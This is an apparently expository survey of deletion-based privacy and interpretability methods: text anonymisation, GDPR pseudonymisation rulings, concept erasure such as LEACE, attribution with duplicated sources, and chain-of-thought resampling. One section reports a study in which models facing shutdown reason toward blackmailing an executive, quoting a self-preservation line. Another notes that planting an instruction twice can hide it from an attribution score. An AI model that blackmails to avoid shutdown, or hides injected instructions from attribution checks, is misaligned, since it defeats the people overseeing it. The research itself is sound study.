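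The researchers also trained classifiers to name the author of each text. The table gives the share of authors the classifiers named correctly at the same medium noise level. An unprepared attacker has trained on ordinary text, and a prepared one on text processed the same way as the target.

| | Original text | Noisy text | After GPT-4o-mini's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, unprepared attacker | 38% | 12% | 23% |
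| Enron, prepared attacker | | 28% | 26% |
| Yelp, unprepared attacker | 95% | 34% | 32% |
| Yelp, prepared attacker | | 76% | 51% |

On the Enron emails, reconstruction nearly doubled the unprepared attacker's success. On the Yelp reviews, it made the prepared attacker much less successful, probably because GPT-4o-mini erased the reviewers' writing habits by rewriting everything in its own style. The forum posts aren't informative here, since the prepared attackers apparently just named the most frequent author. Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues therefore recommend that the owner reconstruct the text before publishing it, as extra protection.

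This is reasonable if the owner publishes only the reconstructed version. If the noisy text is public, an attacker can use either version and will choose the one that reveals more. For the Yelp reviews, the 76% in the table is then the correct measure of the noisy text's protection, rather than the lower figures. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably recover more.

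### What the law asks for

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, organisations should consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify a person. Data that nobody could link to a person by such means are anonymous, and the law no longer covers them. European law sets no value for k or ε. Its standard is closest to the test of surviving a strong attacker, and the result depends on the technology of the day. When an agent can search for the cello teacher for a few dollars, such a search becomes reasonably likely, even though it might not have been ten years ago.

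Readers also differ in their means of recovering deleted information. The Court of Justice of the EU, the bloc's highest court, addressed this in September 2025 in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, known as EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so linking a comment to its writer required extra information. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for EU institutions, found that the board should have told the writers about Deloitte.

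The court held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". If pseudonymisation prevents the recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the board's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, and it knew who they were then. So the court judged that duty from the board's point of view, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them. The court also held that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who holds it. It set aside a lower court's judgment that had favoured the board and sent the case back.

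The pseudonymised version of Ruth's note can therefore be personal data at the hospital, which has her file, but may not be at a laboratory that has only that version. This fits the mathematics, in which what a note reveals depends on what the reader already knows.

The European Commission wanted to write a version of this into the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have made information non-personal for any organisation that can't itself identify the person. According to the wording published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the information wouldn't become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. A laboratory that couldn't recognise Ruth could treat her note as outside the GDPR, even if it might pass the note to a company that could recognise her. The European Data Protection Supervisor warned that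 the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

Member states rejected the Commission's proposal. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their common position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that this position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation. An earlier draft was closer to the Commission's proposal. Tar (2026) reports in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* that the draft would have treated pseudonymised data as non-personal for an organisation unable to identify the individual. A Council working paper proposed moving part of Recital 26 into the binding text and asking the EU's data protection authorities to set out when pseudonymisation is good enough.

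The European Parliament had not settled its position by late October, and negotiations can't begin until it does. In mid-November, the page *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes as planned. The old definition applies until the institutions agree, so a hospital that puts Ruth's note online has to consider everyone who might read it, including her neighbours.

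## Erasing a concept from a model's internal representation

A neural network turns each input into a vector, a list of numbers that the rest of the network uses in place of the original. Hospitals can share these vectors instead of X-rays, which saves storage and computing, according to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). A hospital can first try to delete a sensitive fact from the vectors. Researchers call this attempt concept erasure, even if someone can still recover the concept afterwards.

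Erasing a concept from a model's internal representation is appealing because it might deal with many proxies at once. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought it infeasible to delete every word that hints at gender from a biography, but a single edit to the model's vector for that biography could in principle remove the gender information from all of those words.

To find a concept in the vectors, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the vector. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector $x$ by a weight and adds up the results:

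$$\text{score} = w\cdot x + b$$

The weights $w$ define a direction. Moving a vector along it changes the score, and moving at right angles to it doesn't. To delete the direction, researchers subtract the part of each vector that lies along it:

$$x' = x - \frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

Now $w\cdot x'$ is zero for every input, so this probe gives everybody the same score. A different probe may still work.

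### Debiased word vectors

Early language systems gave each word a fixed vector, with similar words close together. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues worked out a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she", and removed it from the vectors of words that aren't inherently gendered. Two years later, Zhao and colleagues trained word vectors that concentrated gender information in the last number, which users could then drop.

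In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested both methods. They took the words that had leaned most strongly male or female in ordinary vectors, excluding words like "mother", and tried to recover which way each had leaned. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Test | Ordinary vectors | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Gender direction deleted: sort 1,000 words into two clusters | 99.9% | 92.5% |
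| Gender direction deleted: train a classifier on 1,000 words, test it on 4,000 | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Last number dropped: sort 1,000 words into two clusters | 100% | 85.6% |
| Last number dropped: train a classifier on 1,000 words, test it on 4,000 | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Debiasing had moved words relative to "he" and "she" but had hardly moved them relative to each other. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words than to masculine ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The percentages apply only to the most strongly gendered words, whose gender is easiest to recover, but those words were also the main targets of debiasing.

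### Deleting directions until linear probes fail

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed to keep deleting. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept.
2. Delete the probe's direction from every vector.
3. Train a new probe on the edited vectors, and repeat until no linear probe beats the base rate.

Thirty-five rounds of projecting word vectors onto a probe's nullspace, the set of vectors for which the probe's weighted sum is zero, lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten directions learned from data lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions that people had chosen, from pairs such as "he" and "she", lowered it only to 80.7%.

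A small neural network could still recover gender from the edited vectors 85% of the time, but a different non-linear classifier, of the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance. Anyone who had tried only the second classifier would have concluded that the edit had removed gender.

Testing the edited vectors with the old probe is even less informative. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a new probe trained after the old probe's direction was deleted recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. Edits that only shrink a direction are weaker still (*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, 2026). If an edit shrinks a direction to a tenth of its size, a new probe can multiply its weight on that direction by ten and give the same answers as before.

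### Making the averages equal

Repeated deletion can destroy a lot of the vector. To hide words' parts of speech in BERT from linear probes, 20 rounds of nullspace projection deleted 360 directions and still didn't finish the job. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, needed only 17. They had proved that linear probes fail exactly when the average vector is the same for every value of the concept. With $X$ as the vector and $Z$ as the concept, the condition is

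$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=i]=\mathbb{E}[X]\quad\text{for every } i$$

A linear probe's average score for a class is the score it gives to that class's average vector. If all classes have the same average vector, they all get the same average score, and no choice of weights does better than ignoring the vector.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, meets this condition with the smallest possible edit, measured by the average squared change to the vectors:

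$$r(x) = x - W^{+}PW\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the overall average from each vector. $W$ then rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ keeps only the directions that correlate with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from the original vector. For a yes-or-no concept, this deletes at most one direction.

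The guarantee is narrower than the paper's subtitle, "Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form", may suggest. It covers linear predictors, on the data used to fit the formula, when a convex loss measures their success. Convex losses include the ones that probes normally train on, but not a simple count of mistakes. An example with vectors of just one number shows what this leaves out:

| Position | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
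|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Distance from zero | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Both classes have an average of zero, so LEACE changes nothing, and a linear probe trained in the usual way gives all four points the same score. The position still holds one full bit about the class, because the distance from zero reveals the class perfectly, but the trained probe can't use any of it. A linear rule with a hand-picked cut-off can use some of it. Labelling everything above 2 as class 1 gets three of the four points right. The theorem allows this because it covers only convex losses, and a count of mistakes isn't convex.

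### What other readers can recover

He and colleagues applied LEACE to vectors from four image models, then tried to recover attributes of celebrities' faces, such as high cheekbones. The table gives the AUC averaged over 85 pairs, each consisting of an attribute to hide and a task to preserve. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Reader | AUC after LEACE |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, on the data used to fit LEACE | exactly 0.5 |
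| Linear probe, on new people | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Small neural network, on new people | 0.86 to 0.90 |

The exact 0.5 follows from the theorem, so it doesn't show what would happen with new data or other readers. Rounding can also leave a trace of the concept. *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* (2026) reports a case in which, after LEACE, a probe trained step by step was at chance, while one whose best weights were calculated directly was right 83% to 96% of the time. The difference came from rounding errors and disappeared when the calculations kept more digits.

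He and colleagues also tested 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The vectors were meant to help others detect a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. After LEACE, an attacker could still detect tubes with an AUC of 0.77 among patients with the same diagnosis, so the vectors revealed something about tubes that the diagnosis did not. An auditor who checked only the AUC across all patients might miss this, because it was 0.80 and the diagnosis alone would give 0.89.

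LEACE can itself create such a leak. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without. Suppose a linear score is 1 for X-rays with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest. It averages 0.88 for X-rays with a tube and 0.11 for those without. One way to make these averages equal is to subtract 0.77 from the score of every X-ray with a tube. A collapsed lung then scores 0.23 with a tube and 1 without, so the score reveals the tube to anyone who knows the diagnosis. The subtraction also makes treated patients harder to diagnose. In the real data, the AUC of a linear detector of collapsed lungs fell from 0.91 to 0.73.

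He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the concept is associated with the task. Any edit that blocks linear readers both overall and within each diagnosis also destroys the linear signal for the diagnosis. They suggest making the averages equal within each diagnosis instead. This raised the linear detector's score to 0.87 and left the leak within diagnoses at 0.77, but by design it lets readers infer whatever the diagnosis implies about tubes.

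### Blocking non-linear readers

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) called preventing non-linear classifiers from recovering an erased concept "largely an open problem". In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that the best earlier methods left these classifiers 8 to 14 points above chance on BERT's vectors. Their method brought the classifiers close to chance by gradually reducing a measure of statistical dependence that also picks up non-linear patterns. It reduced accuracy less on vectors from more capable models, which seem to represent gender and profession more separately.

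In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to produce an edited vector and another to rebuild the original from the edited vector plus the person's gender. A penalty discourages dependence between the edited vector and gender. Because the second network receives gender separately, the edited vector only has to keep the other information. On the biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues, classifiers given the edited vectors predicted gender correctly about 56% of the time, which is roughly chance, and profession about 74% of the time. At the same level of protection, the best version of Akbari and colleagues' method gave a profession accuracy of about 61%.

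Simai and colleagues prove that their method removes gender completely if the rebuilding is perfect and the edited vector is independent of gender. But training only approximates these conditions, and the proof also assumes that everything else in the vector is unrelated to gender, which isn't true of professions. So the practical evidence for removal is still that the classifiers they tried were bad at recovering gender. Belrose and colleagues suspect that nobody can stop every non-linear classifier from recovering a concept without damaging the vector, unless they know in detail how the data arose, because a vector could in principle hold the concept in encrypted form.

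### Concepts that come back in later layers

Each layer of a network is non-linear, so it can recover information that a linear probe cannot. In the example with four points, a layer that computes the distance from zero turns −3, −1, +1 and +3 into 3, 1, 1 and 3. The class averages now differ, so a linear probe can separate the classes again.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase how spread out an object in the sky appears, but the concept returned after the next attention step, which combines information from different parts of the input. A new linear probe then explained 90.9% of the variation in that property, compared with 91.2% without the erasure. The attention step may have decoded what LEACE left behind or copied the property from somewhere else.

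One response is to erase the concept at every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) deletes the same direction at all 80 layers of a language model. In a method they call concept scrubbing, Belrose and colleagues instead fit a new LEACE edit for each layer in turn, using vectors that have already passed through the earlier edits.

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase parts of speech from several language models and measured how well the models then predicted text. The loss of Meta's LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions made no difference. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24. Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on parts of speech, and that the older method would have exaggerated this reliance. But LEACE may exaggerate it too. It raised the loss of another model, Pythia 6.9B, to 3.57 bits per byte,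 while guessing from word frequencies alone gives a loss of only 2.66. A model that had lost only grammar should still be able to use word frequencies.

### Erasing too much

A drop in performance after erasure may therefore mean that the model used the concept, or only that the edit damaged something else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, explain how the damage arises. Suppose a vector has two numbers, one for profession (positive for surgeons, negative for nurses) and one for gender (positive for men, negative for women). A fair classifier reads only the profession. An ideal gender probe would read only the gender, but if most surgeons in the data are men, a trained probe will often use both, because this separates the groups by a wider margin. Suppose it gives profession a weight of 0.6 and gender 0.8. Deleting that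 direction does this to two surgeons:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | (1, 2) | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| Female surgeon | (1, −2) | (1.6, −1.2) |

Before the edit, the classifier correctly labelled both as surgeons. It now labels the man a nurse, so the edit has introduced the kind of discrimination it was meant to prevent.

Kumar and colleagues looked for this effect in trained networks. One task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to erase was the presence of words like "never" and "nobody", which are more common in contradictions. They trained a classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the classifier had no reason to use it. Nullspace projection should therefore not have changed the classifier's accuracy, but accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever the concept correlated with the right answer in the data used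 for the erasure. The drop in accuracy was therefore not evidence that the classifier had used the concept.

LEACE deletes far fewer directions, but it can still damage correlated information. In the astronomy model, the probe for how spread out an object appears had almost recovered by the end of the network, explaining 91.3% of the variation instead of 93.6%. A probe for redshift, which nobody had tried to erase, fell further, from 91.8% to 86.5%. A comparison edit fitted to shuffled labels lowered it only to 90.8%, but that edit deletes an arbitrary direction, so it doesn't measure the damage from deleting one that correlates with redshift. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend testing any erasure method on a classifier known not to use the concept, because the method should leave that classifier unchanged.

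### What an erasure claim should specify

"We erased gender from the model" says too little to check. A useful claim specifies which readers the edit blocks, at which layer and on what data, and what it costs. For LEACE on BERT, the results of Belrose and colleagues support a claim like this:

Erasing gender from BERT's last layer prevents any linear classifier trained with a convex loss from predicting it better than the base rate on the biographies used to fit the edit. Accuracy at predicting profession falls from 79.3% to 77.3%.

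This guarantees nothing about neural networks, about telling male nurses from female nurses, or about fair decisions. The edit reduced the typical gap between how often the classifier recognised men and women in the same profession from 19.8 points to 8.4. When Belrose and colleagues retrained the profession classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose again to 15.8 points.

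## When deleting a cause changes nothing

An unchanged answer after a deletion can be misleading, just as a drop in performance can. Researchers often delete part of a model's input, or switch off part of the network, and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, they may conclude that the deleted part didn't matter, when in fact something else may have been enough to produce the same answer. For example, if a clerk deletes the word "diabetes" from a record that also mentions insulin, the insulin is enough to reveal the diagnosis.

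Philosophers have argued about this problem for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) starts from David Lewis's 1973 theory, in which one event depends on another if the first wouldn't have happened without the second. Lewis saw that an event doesn't always depend on its cause in this way. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator, and the first fires and kills him. The second sees her pull the trigger and holds his fire, but he would have shot if she hadn't. The dictator would have died without the first assassin, so his death doesn't depend on her, even though she caused it.

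Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before a backup can. If both assassins fire at once and either bullet alone would have been fatal, the death is overdetermined. Here too, the dictator would have died if only one of them had fired, so by the simple test neither shot caused the death.

One remedy is to remove the other cause first. Suppose the second assassin hadn't fired. The dictator would then have lived if the first hadn't fired either, so the first assassin's shot counts as a cause. The same test shows that the second assassin's shot is a cause too. Somebody testing a model this way has to delete the alternatives as well, which requires knowing what they are.

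### Redundant parts of a network

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies these ideas to experiments that switch off one part of a neural network at a time. Suppose two neurons feed a third, whose activity is 0 when neither is active, 0.9 when one is and 0.95 when both are. If both are active, switching off either one lowers the third neuron's activity by only 0.05. Researchers usually ignore effects below some threshold, so they could easily dismiss both neurons, even though switching off both at once would reduce the third neuron's activity to 0.

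Backup components, which take over when another component fails, are a case of preemption. Mueller writes that ordinary tests would find the main component and miss its backup. That is true only if the backup is imperfect, because if it takes over completely, the output doesn't change and the tests miss both.

Testing combinations would solve the problem, but there are too many of them, since a hundred components form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Mueller suggests a greedy search instead, which switches off the most influential component, leaves it off and looks for the next. But in the example with two neurons, neither stands out at the start. Another suggestion is to switch on a neuron in a case where it would normally be inactive and see whether the behaviour appears. This can find both neurons, because either is enough to produce the behaviour by itself.

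Mueller also warns that, as of 2024, nobody had found exact overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each one is detectable. The danger may therefore be limited to whatever a network stores redundantly, though exact repetition is easy to find in a model's input.

### Two documents with the same answer

Suppose a chatbot answers a question using two documents, A and B, that state the same fact. It is right 90% of the time when it has either document or both, and 10% of the time when it has neither.

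Leave-one-out scoring deletes one document at a time and measures the drop in accuracy. Without A, the chatbot still has B and is still right 90% of the time, so A scores zero. B scores zero for the same reason. But deleting both documents because each scored zero would lower accuracy by 80 percentage points.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the 80 points between the documents. Each document's share is the average amount it adds to accuracy when the documents are added one at a time, in every possible order. A adds 80 points if it comes first, raising accuracy from 10% to 90%, and nothing if it comes after B. Its share is therefore 40 points, and B also gets 40.

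For any number of documents, let $N$ be the full set of $n$ documents and $v(T)$ the accuracy with only the documents in $T$. Then the value of document $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the documents in $T$ come before $i$. The bracket is what $i$ adds at that point.

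The Shapley value doesn't reveal that A and B are duplicates, because quite different pairs of documents can get the same values:

| | Accuracy with neither | With one | With both | Leave-one-out score of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both state the same fact | 10% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.4 |
| Each helps independently | 10% | 50% | 90% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Useful only together | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

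The last row is like the file with two exclusive-or fields. Leave-one-out scores distinguish the three cases and correctly predict the effect of deleting one document while keeping the other. Someone trimming a long prompt can therefore use these scores, as long as they recalculate them after every deletion.

Shapley values suit a different purpose, dividing credit or money. *MaxShapley* (2025), which studies how to credit the sources behind AI search results fairly, treats full Shapley values as the standard for judging faster methods. Giving duplicates equal shares invites abuse, even though it seems fair. If A's publisher posted the document twice, each of the three copies would get a third of the credit, and the publisher's share would rise from a half to two thirds.

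Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Twenty documents have 1,048,576 subsets, and the formula uses the accuracy for every one. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore considers the full calculation feasible only for small numbers of documents. Leave-one-out scores need far fewer runs, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) describes a way to estimate all of them with a proven limit on the error. However, even an exact leave-one-out score is zero for a document that has a duplicate in the input.

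### Tracing an answer to its sources

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a cheaper method that deletes many sentences at once:

1. Split the input into sentences and delete a random half or so of them.
2. Measure how likely the model now is to give its original answer.
3. Repeat this, typically 32 times, with a new random selection each time.
4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the likelihood from which sentences were present, using a method that sets most weights to zero.

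Each sentence's weight is its score. In one example, 32 runs were enough to trace a statement about the weather in Antarctica to two of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that the method would struggle when many sources contain the same information, because the answer changes only if all of them are missing. Each run keeps each sentence with probability one half, and a copy makes a difference only in runs that leave out all the other copies. With $n$ copies, each one's average effect is therefore the full effect divided by $2^{n-1}$.

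| Copies of the fact | Shapley: credit per copy | Random deletion: credit per copy | Random deletion: total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 6% | 31% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.2% | 2% |

With ten copies, there is only about a 3% chance that any of the 32 runs leaves out all ten, so the method would probably attribute the answer to no part of the input. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend checking whether the weights correctly predict the effects of a few extra deletions. The weights would pass this check, because the extra deletions would almost certainly also leave at least one copy in place.

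Duplicates are common in real documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long reports, slides and papers. For about one question in five, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the location the benchmark listed as its source. A check by two human reviewers suggests that the true share is closer to a third. For example, one report on an American election survey states in two charts and two passages of text, across two pages, that 92% of voters noticed more mudslinging than in the past.

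Yuan and colleagues then covered the facts with grey boxes or, for a text-only model, masked them in the text. The table shows the share of previously correct answers that stayed correct.

| Model | Repeated fact, official source masked | Repeated fact, all known copies masked | Fact in one place, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% | 33% |
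| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% | 11% |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the official source was masked, but not when every copy was. Masking only the official source would have wrongly suggested that these answers didn't depend on the fact. The samples are small, with 25 to 32 questions per model, and Yuan and colleagues chose questions whose facts they could locate precisely. They also ran ContextCite on the text-only model. When copies were present, the official source got about a third of its usual score, while all the copies together got about as much as a single source normally does. This fits the calculation for two or three copies.

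A score can also be designed to ignore repetition. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) score each part of the input by the mutual information between it and the model's output, given all the other parts. They want to stop repeated text from looking more important than it is, especially when an attacker has planted it. They illustrate this with a walker who gets the same directions from two people, and argue that the first person should get the credit. But they prove that exact duplicates both score zero, so their formula credits neither person. An attacker could therefore hide an instruction from this method by planting it twice.

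### What a deletion test can establish

Yuan and colleagues separate three questions. Deleting one copy of a fact tests whether the model needed that particular copy, and deleting every copy tests whether its answer depended on the fact at all. The third question is which copy the model read, and neither test can determine that.

| Test | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
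| Delete one copy | The model needed that copy, given everything else in the input | The model could manage without that copy, but may still have used it |
| Delete every copy | The answer depended on having the fact in the input | The model has another route to the answer, such as memory, or the tester missed a copy |

Both entries in the middle column assume that the deletion removed the fact and changed nothing else. But masks can mislead a model, and even deleting text without a mask can change the meaning of what is left. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie.

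A duplicate is particularly easy to confuse with the model's memory. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that uses leave-one-out scores to decide whether an answer came from the input or from the model's own knowledge. If no document has a positive score, the rule attributes the answer to the model's own knowledge. For documents A and B, it would attribute the answer to the chatbot's memory, even though the chatbot answers correctly from memory only 10% of the time.

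Changing a fact avoids this confusion better than deleting it does. Lewis took a similar step in 2000, when he revised his theory to depend on whether altering a cause would alter when or how its effect happens. In one of his examples, a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers advance. Silencing either officer would make no difference. But if the major had shouted a different order, the soldiers would have followed it, because they obey the senior officer.

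Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, use this approach on models that answer from retrieved passages and cite them. They replace a fact, usually a date, with a false one in every passage and ask the question again. If the model still gives the true answer instead of the false one in the passages, it is answering from memory. Across six fairly small models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. The four larger models cited passages for 89% to 100% of the claims that came from memory, about as often as for claims they had taken from the passages.

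Leave-one-out scores distinguished the two kinds of claim poorly, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.67. This is expected, because deleting a passage has little effect when the model has memorized the fact or when another passage repeats it.

Substitution also has problems. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the passages but not their titles, and the true dates left in the titles roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory. The rate also depends on the size of the change. For one model, it was 4.6% when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar difficulty for Lewis, whose revised theory needs some limit on how large an alteration can be. The largest model sometimes detected the substitution. In about a quarter of its cases, it gave the false date but added the true one and disputed the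 source.

### Reasoning steps that come back

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have tested whether the written steps matter by deleting them. In an early study, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

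Lanham and colleagues treated an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had reached it before it finished reasoning, but they said no single test was conclusive. Overdetermination is another possible explanation. On the easiest science questions, the model was right 96% of the time with or without written reasoning. It could have used the written steps when it had them, even if it could also answer without them.

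A model that continues writing after a deletion can also put the deleted idea back. Macar and colleagues studied this with a fictional scenario in which an AI system manages a company's email. The system learns that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The researchers collected examples of four models' reasoning that ended in blackmail.

The researchers' basic technique is resampling. They delete a chosen sentence and everything after it from the model's reasoning, then have the model write the rest again 100 times and compare how often each outcome occurs. On this measure, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important, partly because the model often restated the deleted idea a few lines later.

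To measure how persistently an idea returns, they search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If it is close enough, they delete that sentence too and resample from there. The original sentence's resilience is the number of rounds until no close match appears.

They then recalculate importance using only the runs in which the idea never returns. The formula is the same as for missingness bias, but here it compares how often each outcome occurs when the original sentence is present and when its content stays absent. The six possible outcomes range from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. An importance of zero means that losing the idea does not change how often each outcome occurs.

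Planning statements, such as a proposal to email Kyle and threaten to expose the affair, were hard to remove, and removing them had a large effect. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, an importance of 0.002 would correspond to a shift from 50% to about 53%.

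The result for planning may be exaggerated. If a run never mentions a plan to threaten Kyle, the model was probably already likely to do something else, so selecting such runs would lower the blackmail rate even if the planning sentence had no influence. The same selection should, if anything, have exaggerated the effect of self-preservation statements, which makes their tiny score more convincing. But that score measures the effect of the statements, not of the motive. The emails about the wipe were still in the prompt, and the network could have acted on them without writing anything about survival. Macar and colleagues accept that their method can't settle whether self-preservation plays a part.

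They also found that the source of an edit matters. Inserting handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern hardly changed the blackmail rate, but inserting sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point lowered it much more, in some cases to zero. A clumsy edit can therefore make a step in the reasoning look unimportant.

### A hint that outlasts its deletion

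Macar and colleagues also tested whether a hint still influences a model after it is removed. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose the hinted answer at least ten percentage points more often. For each question, they picked one piece of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

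Then they deleted the hint from the question, gave the model the first sentence of that reasoning, and had it finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The more of the reasoning they gave the model, the more often it chose the hinted answer, even though it had never seen the hint. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which facts to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had the hint.

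The hint still had an influence through ordinary sentences in the reasoning, much as a job application can carry information about the applicant's sex without stating it. The experiment doesn't establish how strong this influence is, because Macar and colleagues chose reasoning that had ended in the hinted answer. Such reasoning would make a model more likely to give that answer even if no hint had prompted it. A comparison with reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would help to separate the hint's influence from this effect. Still, someone who deletes a misleading hint from a conversation should also delete any reasoning the model wrote while the hint was in its input.

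## Self-repair: when a network compensates for an ablated part

When researchers switch off, or ablate, one part of a language model, later parts often behave differently and the model's predictions worsen much less than expected. Researchers call this self-repair. The name is a little misleading, because the ablated part stays off and only the output recovers, usually only partly.

Like a duplicate document in a model's input, self-repair can make an important component look irrelevant.

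### Heads, neurons and direct effects

A transformer processes text in layers, most of which have two parts. The attention part consists of several heads, each of which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, is a large set of neurons that process each token separately. Every head and neuron adds its output to a running total, a vector called the residual stream, from which later layers take their input. At the end, the model rescales this vector and converts it into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

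Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too, as long as the rescaling is held fixed. If $c_i$ is the output of component $i$ and $w$ is the direction that raises the logit of the correct token, then

$$\text{logit} = \sum_i w\cdot c_i + \text{constant}$$

The term $w\cdot c_i$ is the direct effect of component $i$, which excludes any effect the component has through later components. A head that only supplies information to other heads can be essential and still have a direct effect near zero.

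An ablation measures the total effect. Researchers replace the component's output, let the rest of the network respond, and see how far the logit moves. They have three usual choices of replacement:

| Type of ablation | What replaces the output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | The component may never output zeros, so later layers get input unlike anything they met in training |
| Mean | The component's average output over many texts | The average may not match its output on any real text |
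| Resample | The component's output on another, randomly chosen text | The result depends on which text it was, so one draw isn't enough |

### Backup heads, the Hydra effect and copy suppression

Self-repair first turned up in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "Clara and Tom went to the market, and Tom gave a flower to". They traced the right answer, "Clara", largely to three heads that copy the name to the output, and called them name movers. When they ablated the name movers, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over much of the copying. They also found negative name movers, which make the right name less likely. This effect weakened when the name movers were ablated.

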